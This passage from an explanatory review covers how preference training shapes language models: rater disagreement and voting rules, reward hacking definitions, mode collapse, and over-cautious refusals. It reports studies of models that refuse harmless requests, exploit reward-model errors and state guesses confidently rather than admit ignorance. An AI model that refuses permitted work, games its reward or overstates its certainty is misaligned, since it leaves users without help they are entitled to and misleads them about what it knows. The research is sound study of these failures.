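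Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same raters' preferences. In the three-answer example, a is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other answer head-to-head, but b wins under the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that developers could apply some other rules with the same kind of data. One is Copeland's rule, which scores each answer by its head-to-head wins minus its losses, and under which a wins here. Applying Copeland's rule requires a model that predicts how raters split on each pair, instead of one that gives each answer a single score.

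Other rules for combining preferences need information that pooled comparisons don't contain. Suppose half the raters rank three answers B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B. The raters split evenly on every pair, and nobody ranks A first. If the rankings are instead A, B, C and C, B, A, the raters still split evenly on every pair, but now half of them rank A first. A developer who wants to choose the answer with the most first-choice votes therefore has to ask for rankings of all three.

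The analogy with voting is limited, partly because an election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous number of answers, many nearly identical. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) also point out that the model changes while developers collect feedback. The Borda count depends on which answers raters compare, so a changing set of answers can change the ranking even if nobody's preferences change. Social choice theory can still show what a rule rewards, but a guarantee proved for a fixed list of candidates may not hold for a chatbot.

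### Whether raters have one preference to learn

Researchers can measure which of two answers raters choose, but raters may have no collective preference among many answers until someone picks a rule for combining their choices. Majority preferences can even form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. Then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, so whichever answer the model gives, most raters would prefer a different one.

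Whether a model has hacked its reward can therefore depend on the rule used to combine raters' preferences. In the three-answer example, a model that switches from a to b raises both its score and its average win rate, so the switch is not hacking if the true reward is the Borda count. If the true reward is highest for the Condorcet winner, the switch lowers the true reward, so it is hacking.

Sharpening a 60/40 split into 98/2 doesn't fit the formal definitions of reward hacking. Both Skalse et al. and Laidlaw et al. judge a model by the average reward of its answers. The average for a mixture of two answers always lies between their rewards, so no true reward of this kind can rank a 60/40 mixture above both answers. People who object to the 98/2 split want the whole set of answers to be representative, which is not a property of any single answer.

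When there are only two answers, the reward model matches new judgments from raters because its score correctly represents the 60/40 split. With three answers, the reward model favours b over a even though 60% of raters choose a. This mismatch comes from forcing different opinions onto one scale and exists before any optimisation begins, though it could be mistaken for overoptimisation.

More information would not remove the disagreement in these examples, since every rater is already informed. In real data, some disagreement comes from mistakes that raters would correct if they checked, so raters might disagree less if they were informed.

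Informed verdicts can be compared with developers' intention only if the developers have said how they want to settle disagreements. On jailbreaks their intention is usually clear, because developers who collect harmlessness judgements don't want a harmful answer to score higher for being helpful. When the pooled reward model does score such an answer higher, it has a specification problem, since its training data didn't include which standard each rater was applying. For the income inequality question, developers might want the majority's answer, a representative mixture or a summary of all the views, and there is no intention for the model to violate until they choose.

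## Bland and uniform writing

Preference training can narrow what a model writes even when raters agree and every answer they prefer is good. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a user who asks a chatbot for a coffee joke five times and always gets the one about the coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this mode collapse, which means that a model keeps giving a few similar answers when many others would be acceptable. Unlike preference collapse, it doesn't depend on raters disagreeing.

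Blandness and uniformity are separate complaints. A reader can recognise a bland answer on its own, for instance by its worn-out metaphor, but has to see many answers to notice that they are uniform. Repetition doesn't make an individual answer worse, so a joke about coffee is just as good a joke if the model tells it to everyone.

In the 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous writer Janus described an OpenAI model that kept giving nearly the same answers to open-ended questions, and blamed RLHF. According to a later correction, OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF. The repetition was real, but researchers still disagree about which stage of training caused it.

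### How similar the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models. An embedding model converted every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction, so that answers with similar meanings point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, and is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated texts. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

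Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request, so a score of 0.8 is less striking than it looks. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, whatever ideas they express. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but caution that this only gives a sense of the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about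 0.7, and between 20% and 32% exceeded 0.8. The models do still repeat themselves, since 61% of pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two groups of answers, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to identify what time was compared to in each of 2,150 answers from Jiang's models. About 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, with the rest spread over many other comparisons. When Schaeffer's team tested newer models on 12 topics, metaphors about time were among the least varied, so the example overstates how uniform metaphors are in general.

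Neither team could say whether people would have been more original. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and human writers might choose it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models' answers with people's on some other tasks by measuring how often two independent answers to the same question coincide. On opinion surveys, three of the four models tested had a typical rate 1.6 to 2.9 times that of human respondents. On programming problems, the measure was how similar the programs' structures were. The ratio of model to human similarity ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did.

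### A preference for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* traces mode collapse to the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The paper's hypothesis is that raters carry this typicality bias into their judgements of answers, preferring familiar text to equally good but less familiar text. It represents the reward as

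r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + noise.

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness. The second term stands for familiarity, since a model trained on a huge collection of text gives familiar wording a high probability. The weight α determines how much familiarity adds to the reward.

The researchers estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with probabilities from GLM 4.5 Base. With no typicality bias, the estimate would have been close to zero.

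However, one of two correct answers may be clearer or better organised, and a language model may also assign it a higher probability for that reason. Part of the measured bias could therefore be a preference for good writing. Matching the answers on clarity as well as correctness would give a stricter test.

Even a modest bias can have a large effect after training. Within the ideal trained model's factor of exp(r/β), the familiarity term contributes exp(α · log π_ref/β), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combined with the π_ref already in the formula, this gives

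π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the reference model produces the first twice as often as the second. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6, so the odds rise from 2:1 to 2⁶:1, or 64:1. The second joke's share falls from one in three to about one in 65.

These numbers are illustrative and not in the paper's units. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If 0.57 is applied to the per-token average and β is set to 0.1 on the same reward scale, γ is about 1.57 for answers of 10 tokens and only 1.03 for answers of 200 tokens. Typicality bias might then considerably sharpen a model's distribution over one-line jokes but hardly affect its distribution over long stories. The data are much better evidence for the direction of the bias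 than for the size of its effect on a trained model.

### What the training objective asks for

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that training would often produce uniform answers even with flawless data and unlimited computing power. Their analysis starts from the odds between two answers in the ideal trained model:

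π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, training with β = 0.001, a value the researchers describe as common, makes the higher-scored answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Given two equally likely and excellent stories with scores of 8.0 and 7.9, the trained model would almost never write the second.

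If two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1, and their odds stay as they were in the reference model. A correct solution that the reference model gives four times as often as another with the same reward remains four times as likely, whatever the value of β. Weakening the KL penalty therefore doesn't make a rare answer more likely relative to an equally good common one.

A rare answer can overtake a common one only if it has a higher reward. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a probability of about 1.7% under the reference model, while a rarer one had a reward of 1 and a probability of about 0.26%. The ideal model gives both equally often only when β is 0.132. It favours the common answer at higher values of β and the rarer one at lower values.

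To test the theory on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose randomly between the numbers 1 and 2. Either number earned the same reward of 1 if the format was right. All but one of the ordinary training runs produced a model that gave only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

The formula for equal rewards predicts that the ideal model would keep its original odds, so it can't explain how far this collapse goes or why a run would settle on 2. Training by trial and error probably adds its own pressure. A model that always answers 1 earns the same average reward as one that alternates, so if chance pushes a model towards one number, the reward doesn't pull it back. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximising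 average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by its probability, so that common outcomes earn less.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, which raises the rewards of good but rare answers. Among answers above a chosen quality threshold, it picks the one most probable under the reference model and gives each of the others a bonus of β · log(π_ref(common)/π_ref(rare)). If the reference model gives one good answer 80% of the time and another 20%, and β = 0.1, the rarer one receives a bonus of 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14 points. The ideal model then gives both equally often. The bonus is the reverse of typicality bias because it gives higher rewards to less familiar text.

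In the experiment with two numbers, many runs with MARA produced models that gave both about equally often. The researchers also trained a chat model on real conversations and tested it on a curated set of prompts. The better of two versions of MARA raised the average number of distinct answers from 4.0 before training to 4.6, compared with about 3.9 after training with two standard methods. But by a measure based on embeddings, answers from models trained with MARA were no more varied than those from models trained with standard methods.

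### Imitating a narrow set of examples

Both explanations concern training on rewards or preferences, which usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied the answers were after each training stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release the intermediate versions. They tested versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and measuring the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

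Three lines of models start from the same base model, which has had no training as an assistant. The Think line learned to reason step by step from 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct line continued from the fine-tuned Think model with 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The RL-Zero line skipped imitation and DPO. The table shows the change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

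| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models end with similar variety but lose it at different points in training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss to its training examples, which came from two teacher models and so resemble one another more than answers from many sources do. The fine-tuned Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model but was more varied, which suggests that broader examples can restore some variety. But the two lines also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of broader data.

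The effect was especially clear in creative writing. Variety in stories fell by about 63% in both lines, from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories among 16 to 2.6, but both final models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the base model's variety and won only about half of their comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge instead of people, so the win rates might partly reflect a language model's preference for conventional stories. A large advantage over the base model is still plausible, because base models have not learned to follow instructions.

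The stories became more alike in meaning while their wording became more varied. On a measure of distinct short word sequences, the Think line rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Checking a model for repeated phrases would therefore miss most of the uniformity in its stories.

Some of the lost variety was worth losing, because a base model that makes many different mistakes gives more varied answers than a model that has learned the right one. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the decline in variety remained when they compared only correct answers. That share was 83% on a test of following instructions and 38% on a programming test.

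### Habits from pretraining

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the habits further back to pretraining, when a model learns to continue ordinary text. They found that in four models from the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 families, answers to Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages increased the similarity only modestly. Nearly the same requests had the most uniform answers after fine-tuning and at the end of training.

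The researchers then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these taught it to write metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [something]", but none covered the five test topics or used the comparisons the researchers expected for those topics. The fine-tuned model still had a clear favourite comparison for four of the five topics, such as a river for time. The examples had taught it only the format, so the favourites most likely came from pretraining.

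Next, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor for each test topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor was already the model's favourite, it made up 48% to 92% of later answers. When it was the model's sixth most common, it made up only 1% to 12%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify uniformity but not introduce it. Their results limit this claim, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for the model to learn it.

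They also found the favourites in base models. When they prompted the Llama base model with "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", it produced varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its metaphors were about rivers. With the same prompt, the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers. A prompt that listed three familiar metaphors, beginning with life as a journey, also made answers more uniform, but this is weaker evidence because a model is likely to continue a list of clichés with another cliché.

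The fine-tuning experiments used one base model and five topics, and the researchers did not examine the pretraining text. The dominant comparison in a base model sometimes changed after alignment training. Pretraining seems to supply several candidate comparisons, and later stages influence which one dominates.

### How the explanations fit together

The explanations conflict most over timing. If uniformity is largely in place after supervised fine-tuning, raters' preferences and the KL-regularised objective can't have directly caused most of it, because neither is used until later. The Think line lost 62% of its variety during supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in DPO. In the Instruct line, however, DPO accounted for about a third of the total loss of variety, so preferences can contribute when earlier training has left some variety to remove.

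Raters may also influence a model indirectly. The examples for Olmo 3's Instruct line came partly from GPT-4 and similar models, which had already gone through preference training. A new model that imitates their answers can inherit their raters' taste for familiar text without receiving a reward. So the stage at which variety disappears isn't always where the taste originated.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the collapse to the data used after pretraining, whereas Fortier and colleagues think it is already latent in the base model. Their findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. A base model continues every kind of text, including bad poetry and arguments between strangers, so its answers vary widely. Fine-tuning teaches it to write as a helpful assistant, and narrower examples make that role narrower. Pretraining would then determine what a helpful assistant typically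 writes, such as what it compares time to.

The formula in *Verbalized Sampling* shows how the influences compound. Suppose a base model favours one metaphor over an equally good one by 2:1, and fine-tuning raises this to 4:1. If raters have no typicality bias and both metaphors earn the same reward, preference training leaves the odds at 4:1, as GX-Chen and colleagues' result for equal rewards requires. If typicality bias makes γ = 6, preference training raises the odds to 4⁶:1, or 4,096:1. Without fine-tuning, the same bias would have raised the base model's 2:1 odds to 64:1. The later stages can therefore amplify a small preference in the base model until it is overwhelming.

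### What remedies show about the cause

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no training. Instead of requesting one joke, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. The most typical answer to this request is a varied list, so a model that favours typical answers will produce one. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Preference training had therefore not erased the other jokes. But this doesn't show that raters' bias had hidden them, since a change of prompt might also reduce uniformity caused by fine-tuning or pretraining.

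Other changes to the prompt have had mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The share of answers expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, counting only answers whose main idea a language model could identify. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, and variety didn't recover. They infer that changing how a trained model generates answers can't solve the problem alone, but they tested only one such change, and asking for several answers at once did work.

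Fine-tuning on human answers can also help, although Fortier and colleagues' sandwich experiment might suggest otherwise. After Skobelev and colleagues trained four models on enough survey responses, each model's answers matched one another about as often as people's did. On programming problems, training moved both the models that had been too uniform and those that had been too varied towards the human level. These tasks have a known human distribution to imitate, which makes them easier than deciding how varied stories should be.

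Prompts, training examples and rewards can each change how varied a model's answers are, as one would expect if the effects of several causes multiply. A remedy's success is therefore weak evidence about which cause came first, and a failure can be just as uninformative. For example, one sampling method's failure to make models' answers varied has been taken as evidence that the models need different training. Schaeffer and colleagues criticise this inference, pointing to evidence that the method doesn't increase variety in the first place.

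### A property that raters never score

Raters may see several answers to a prompt at once, as InstructGPT's raters did, but they rank individual answers, and the reward model then scores each answer separately. If a model tells the same good joke 50 times, the joke earns the same high score every time. Uniformity therefore looks like a specification problem, because the developers may want variety but did not include it in the reward.

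Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards averages the rewards of single answers, so it doesn't cover uniformity, just as it doesn't cover a sharpened 60/40 split. But it can cover blandness. Suppose a fresh metaphor has a true reward of 1 and a familiar one 0.9, but the proxy reward adds 0.3 for familiarity. A model that switches to the familiar metaphor raises its proxy reward from 1 to 1.2 and lowers its true reward from 1 to 0.9. This assumes that familiarity has no value of its own, which is doubtful because readers understand familiar text more easily.

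Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a model hacks its reward only if it ends up worse than it was before optimisation. Olmo 3 does not meet this condition if the true reward is the quality of each story, because the final models beat the base model almost every time. Applying the definition to uniformity would require treating a set of 16 stories as a single output and deciding how much variety is worth. Suppose, with invented quality scores, that average quality rises from 3 to 7 while the number of distinct stories falls from 6.9 to 2.6. If each distinct story is worth half a point, the value of the set rises from 6.45 to 8.3. If each is worth a full point, the value falls from 9.9 to 9.6, and the model meets the definition of reward hacking.

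Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' test is easier to meet, because it compares the result with the best attainable one. If variety has any value, a reward that ignores it will usually produce a worse set of stories than was possible, and so count as misspecified. If the developers wanted varied stories, the result also meets Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, and the reward is again at fault.

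Uniform writing counts as misspecified-reward exploitation only if reinforcement learning taught it. Uniformity that a model acquired from pretraining or from imitating examples does not qualify, because that training used no reward. Uniform writing is not task gaming either, because a model that tells the usual coffee joke has done what the user asked.

Some of this may still be reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models tracked the average ratings less well among answers of similar quality. If people value two answers equally but a reward model scores one higher, training with a small β will favour that answer almost exclusively. The language model would then be exploiting an error in the reward model, which counts as hacking whichever true reward one chooses. However, some of the weaker agreement is a statistical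 effect, because any score will predict ratings less well among answers whose ratings hardly differ. Jiang and colleagues also did not test whether the errors favour familiar answers.

### When one good answer is enough

In comments on the 2022 post, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, pointed out that people often want a single best answer. In those cases, a model should concentrate on that answer. Someone who needs one bedtime story gains nothing from the other stories the model might have written, and would probably prefer a conventional story that works to an unusual one that doesn't.

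This defence is convincing for a user who asks once and has no reason to care what other people receive. It is less convincing for someone looking for ideas, as in about 15% of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected, though such a user can ask for several answers at once. But if a thousand applicants ask for help with the same job application, each may receive an excellent letter, and the employer will receive a thousand similar ones. Neither the applicants nor a rater who judges one letter at a time can see the problem.

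The evidence for typicality bias comes from people's ratings, so a reward model that perfectly predicted how raters would judge new answers would learn the bias too. Whether reward models exaggerate it is an open question. To find out, researchers could adapt Bharadwaj and colleagues' method by rewriting answers to make them more or less familiar, then comparing how people and reward models judge the same pairs.

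Raters' judgment once they are better informed may depend on what they learn. With more time on one answer, they might stop assuming that easy reading means better content. If they found out that a model gives nine in ten users the same metaphor, they wouldn't learn how well the metaphor is written, but some would probably lose interest in it, while others would still choose it for their own use. Researchers could test this by showing raters a sample of the model's other answers and asking them to judge again.

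If informed raters still prefer the familiar answer, any remaining conflict is between their preference and what the developers intended. Developers who want varied writing would have to specify how much quality they would give up for it, and on which requests. They would also have to score answers in sets, because adding "be original" to the raters' instructions may only lead the model to overuse a different metaphor.

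## Over-cautious refusals and misplaced confidence

Raters, or the instructions they follow, seldom penalize certain kinds of answers. A rater who checks only for harm will find no fault with a refusal, and one who doesn't check facts may mistake a confident error for knowledge. Models trained on such judgements have refused harmless requests and stated guesses as facts.

### Why Anthropic's raters rewarded evasion

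The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues pooled were collected to train an early Anthropic assistant, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes. For the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. Training then treated the other answer as the better one. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

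At one stage, many of the models Bai and colleagues trained gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers explain that replying "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. A model only has to recognise harmful requests to do this, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The models' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range found in the comparisons, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

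They would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. But crowdworkers had steered each conversation towards the more harmful answer, so the model learned from the comparisons what to avoid, but had no examples in the later turns of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Anthropic partly corrected the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

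### A different criterion

Later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional AI* that the assistant was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful messages. After one objectionable message, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

Their new method replaced people's judgements of harmlessness with a language model's. First, a model criticised and revised its own answers to harmful requests according to short written principles, and a new model learned to imitate the revisions. A language model then compared pairs of answers using one of 16 principles, chosen at random for each pair. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive" and explained its objections when it declined a request.

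Anthropic also changed its instructions to the crowdworkers who evaluated the models, asking them to prefer the more thoughtful answer to the more evasive one when both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the harmlessness ratings of the assistant trained on the old comparisons fell during the later stages of its training. The researchers suspect that it was becoming increasingly evasive.

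The decline in ratings with further training resembles overoptimisation, but the new raters were applying a different standard from the one the reward model had learned, so their ratings can't show that the reward model was inaccurate by the old one. Anthropic had also recruited these raters through a different company, so the instruction may not explain all of the difference from earlier results.

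Overoptimisation also occurred in models trained with written principles. *Constitutional AI* reports that models trained for too long became harsh or added boilerplate. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one rejected the idea, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers reduced this by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction. They also restricted the AI judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because these were close to 0 or 1 when it reasoned step by step. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a 99% preference, so the model could gain much less reward from extreme answers.

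### Explicit rules about refusing

OpenAI found that raters without precise instructions rely on their own ideas of a good answer, which can make a model overcautious or judgmental. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

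Mu and colleagues instead break the desired behaviour into simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user or complies with the request. A language model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

R_total = R_RM + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

R_RM is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The researchers fit the weights w so that the total ranks sample answers in the order their policy requires. If the model should refuse, a brief, polite refusal ranks first, a preachy one lower, and a harmful answer last. If the request is safe, a helpful answer ranks above a refusal. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grading model's prompts.

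The researchers compared this method with training on helpfulness alone and with training that added human safety ratings. The annotators who supplied those ratings had detailed instructions and several months' experience. Members of the research team then judged the three models' responses without knowing which model had written them. The team labeled 283 of the prompts as ones the model should answer and 70 as ones it should refuse.

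| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Explicit rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules cut needless refusals from about 15% to 3%, but they also allowed some unsafe answers. In an automatic evaluation with 1,338 prompts, needless refusals fell from 15.6% with human ratings to 5.1% with rules, while unsafe answers rose from 1.0% to 6.1%.

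Mu and colleagues combine the two percentages in a score that weights both kinds of error equally. In the human evaluation, the model trained with rules scored 97.1 and the model trained on human ratings scored 91.7. The model with no safety training scored 95.8, even though it avoided unsafe content only 69% of the time on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. On the same prompts, the model trained with rules avoided it 96% of the time and the model trained on human ratings 99.8%. A developer who thinks an unsafe answer is much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably choose the model trained on human ratings.

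### Rewarding partial help

When training rewards a model for refusing the right requests, whether it answers depends heavily on how suspicious a request sounds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

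OpenAI's newer method, which it used for GPT-5, scores the answer instead of the request:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Both scores range from 0 to 1, and helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal. A detailed answer to a dangerous question might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward would be 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe general explanation might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Refusing is still better than giving dangerous details, but it no longer earns the full reward.

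Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, using two models that differed only in their safety training. The method made answers to ambiguous requests safer, and answers to both ambiguous and harmless requests slightly more helpful. Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than 1 point on a four-point scale. That scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and an answer with concrete alternatives 3, so the gain shows that refusals became more informative, not that the model refused fewer harmless requests.

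Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They considered 90% of the safe completions safe, compared with 87% of the answers from the model trained to refuse. They found the safe completion more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They also usually preferred it when asked which answer better balanced helpfulness and safety. This suggests that Anthropic's earlier raters rewarded evasion because of the question they were asked, not because people generally like refusals.

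### Refusal rates in 2026

Measured refusal rates depend heavily on which requests are tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of these prompts may have deserved a refusal, so the rates of needless refusal are probably lower.

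*RefusalBench* (2026) found much higher rates on biology research questions. Across the models tested, 20.0% of attempts at harmless questions (845 of 4,226) ended in refusal, and another 18.0% produced only a partial answer. Three models refused more than half of the harmless questions. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of them but only 51.9% of borderline ones, so its refusals did not follow the level of risk.

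Developers' own tests are more favourable. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of over-refusal of any recent model, and OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. *Section 8*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 0.04% of harmless questions about child safety, compared with 0.67% for Claude Opus 4.6. But when Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in its programming tool, Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

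Some refusals come from separate safeguards rather than preference training. In July 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 would not explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). One user saw a message attributing such flags to safeguards that were "intentionally broad right now". For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers, programs that screen conversations, would continue to block some harmless uses as a precaution. A refusal rate that outsiders measure may therefore include these deliberate blocks as well as refusals the model learned from raters.

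### Admitting uncertainty

Refusals did well when raters were looking for harm, but admissions of ignorance do badly when raters are looking for help. Bai and colleagues tested Anthropic's early reward model on 221 pairs of answers and found three on which it was confidently wrong. In all three, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In one pair, about how US presidential elections work, the honest answer admitted not knowing and suggested a Google search. The other claimed that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of their votes, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270.

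The researchers had written the misleading answer themselves, and the reward model may have scored it wrongly because its training data contained only answers written by models. But crowdworkers made similar mistakes. They often preferred answers with broken web links, even though Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful".

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined whether raters reward certainty or only penalise doubt. It compared plain statements with those containing strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", or weakeners, such as "I'm not sure". A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with strengtheners 0.82 and statements with weakeners −1.86. In human comparison data, raters were biased against weakeners but did not favour strengtheners, which were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Models trained with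 RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners, whereas base models and models trained only to follow instructions used more weakeners.

The reward model may have exaggerated the raters' preferences. If its scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference of 3.21 between plain statements and those with strengtheners implies that raters would choose the plain one 96% of the time. Chosen and rejected answers contain similar shares of strengtheners, which suggests a much weaker preference. This comparison is rough because the scores and shares measure different things.

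Later tests found the same bias in other reward models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added different confidence ratings to identical answers, and the reward models scored the more confident versions higher, whether the test dataset marked the answer as better or worse. In 2026, Fein and colleagues found that all the reward models they tested preferred incorrect answers stated directly to hedged incorrect ones. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. A correction based on how the models represent hedging internally reduced this bias.

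A model can gain by guessing confidently if raters rarely notice its mistakes. Suppose a confident answer earns 1 point if it is correct or if the rater misses the error, and −1 if the rater catches it, while "I don't know" earns 0. If the model is right 30% of the time and raters catch 20% of errors, guessing earns 0.72 points on average. If raters caught every error, guessing would earn −0.4 on average, so admitting ignorance would score higher.

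*The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay without new data, argues that models learn overconfidence because raters reward answers that look knowledgeable. But how raters treat uncertainty also depends on their instructions. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward epistemic humility, which may be why the model hedged when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin.

### Refusing more than raters reward

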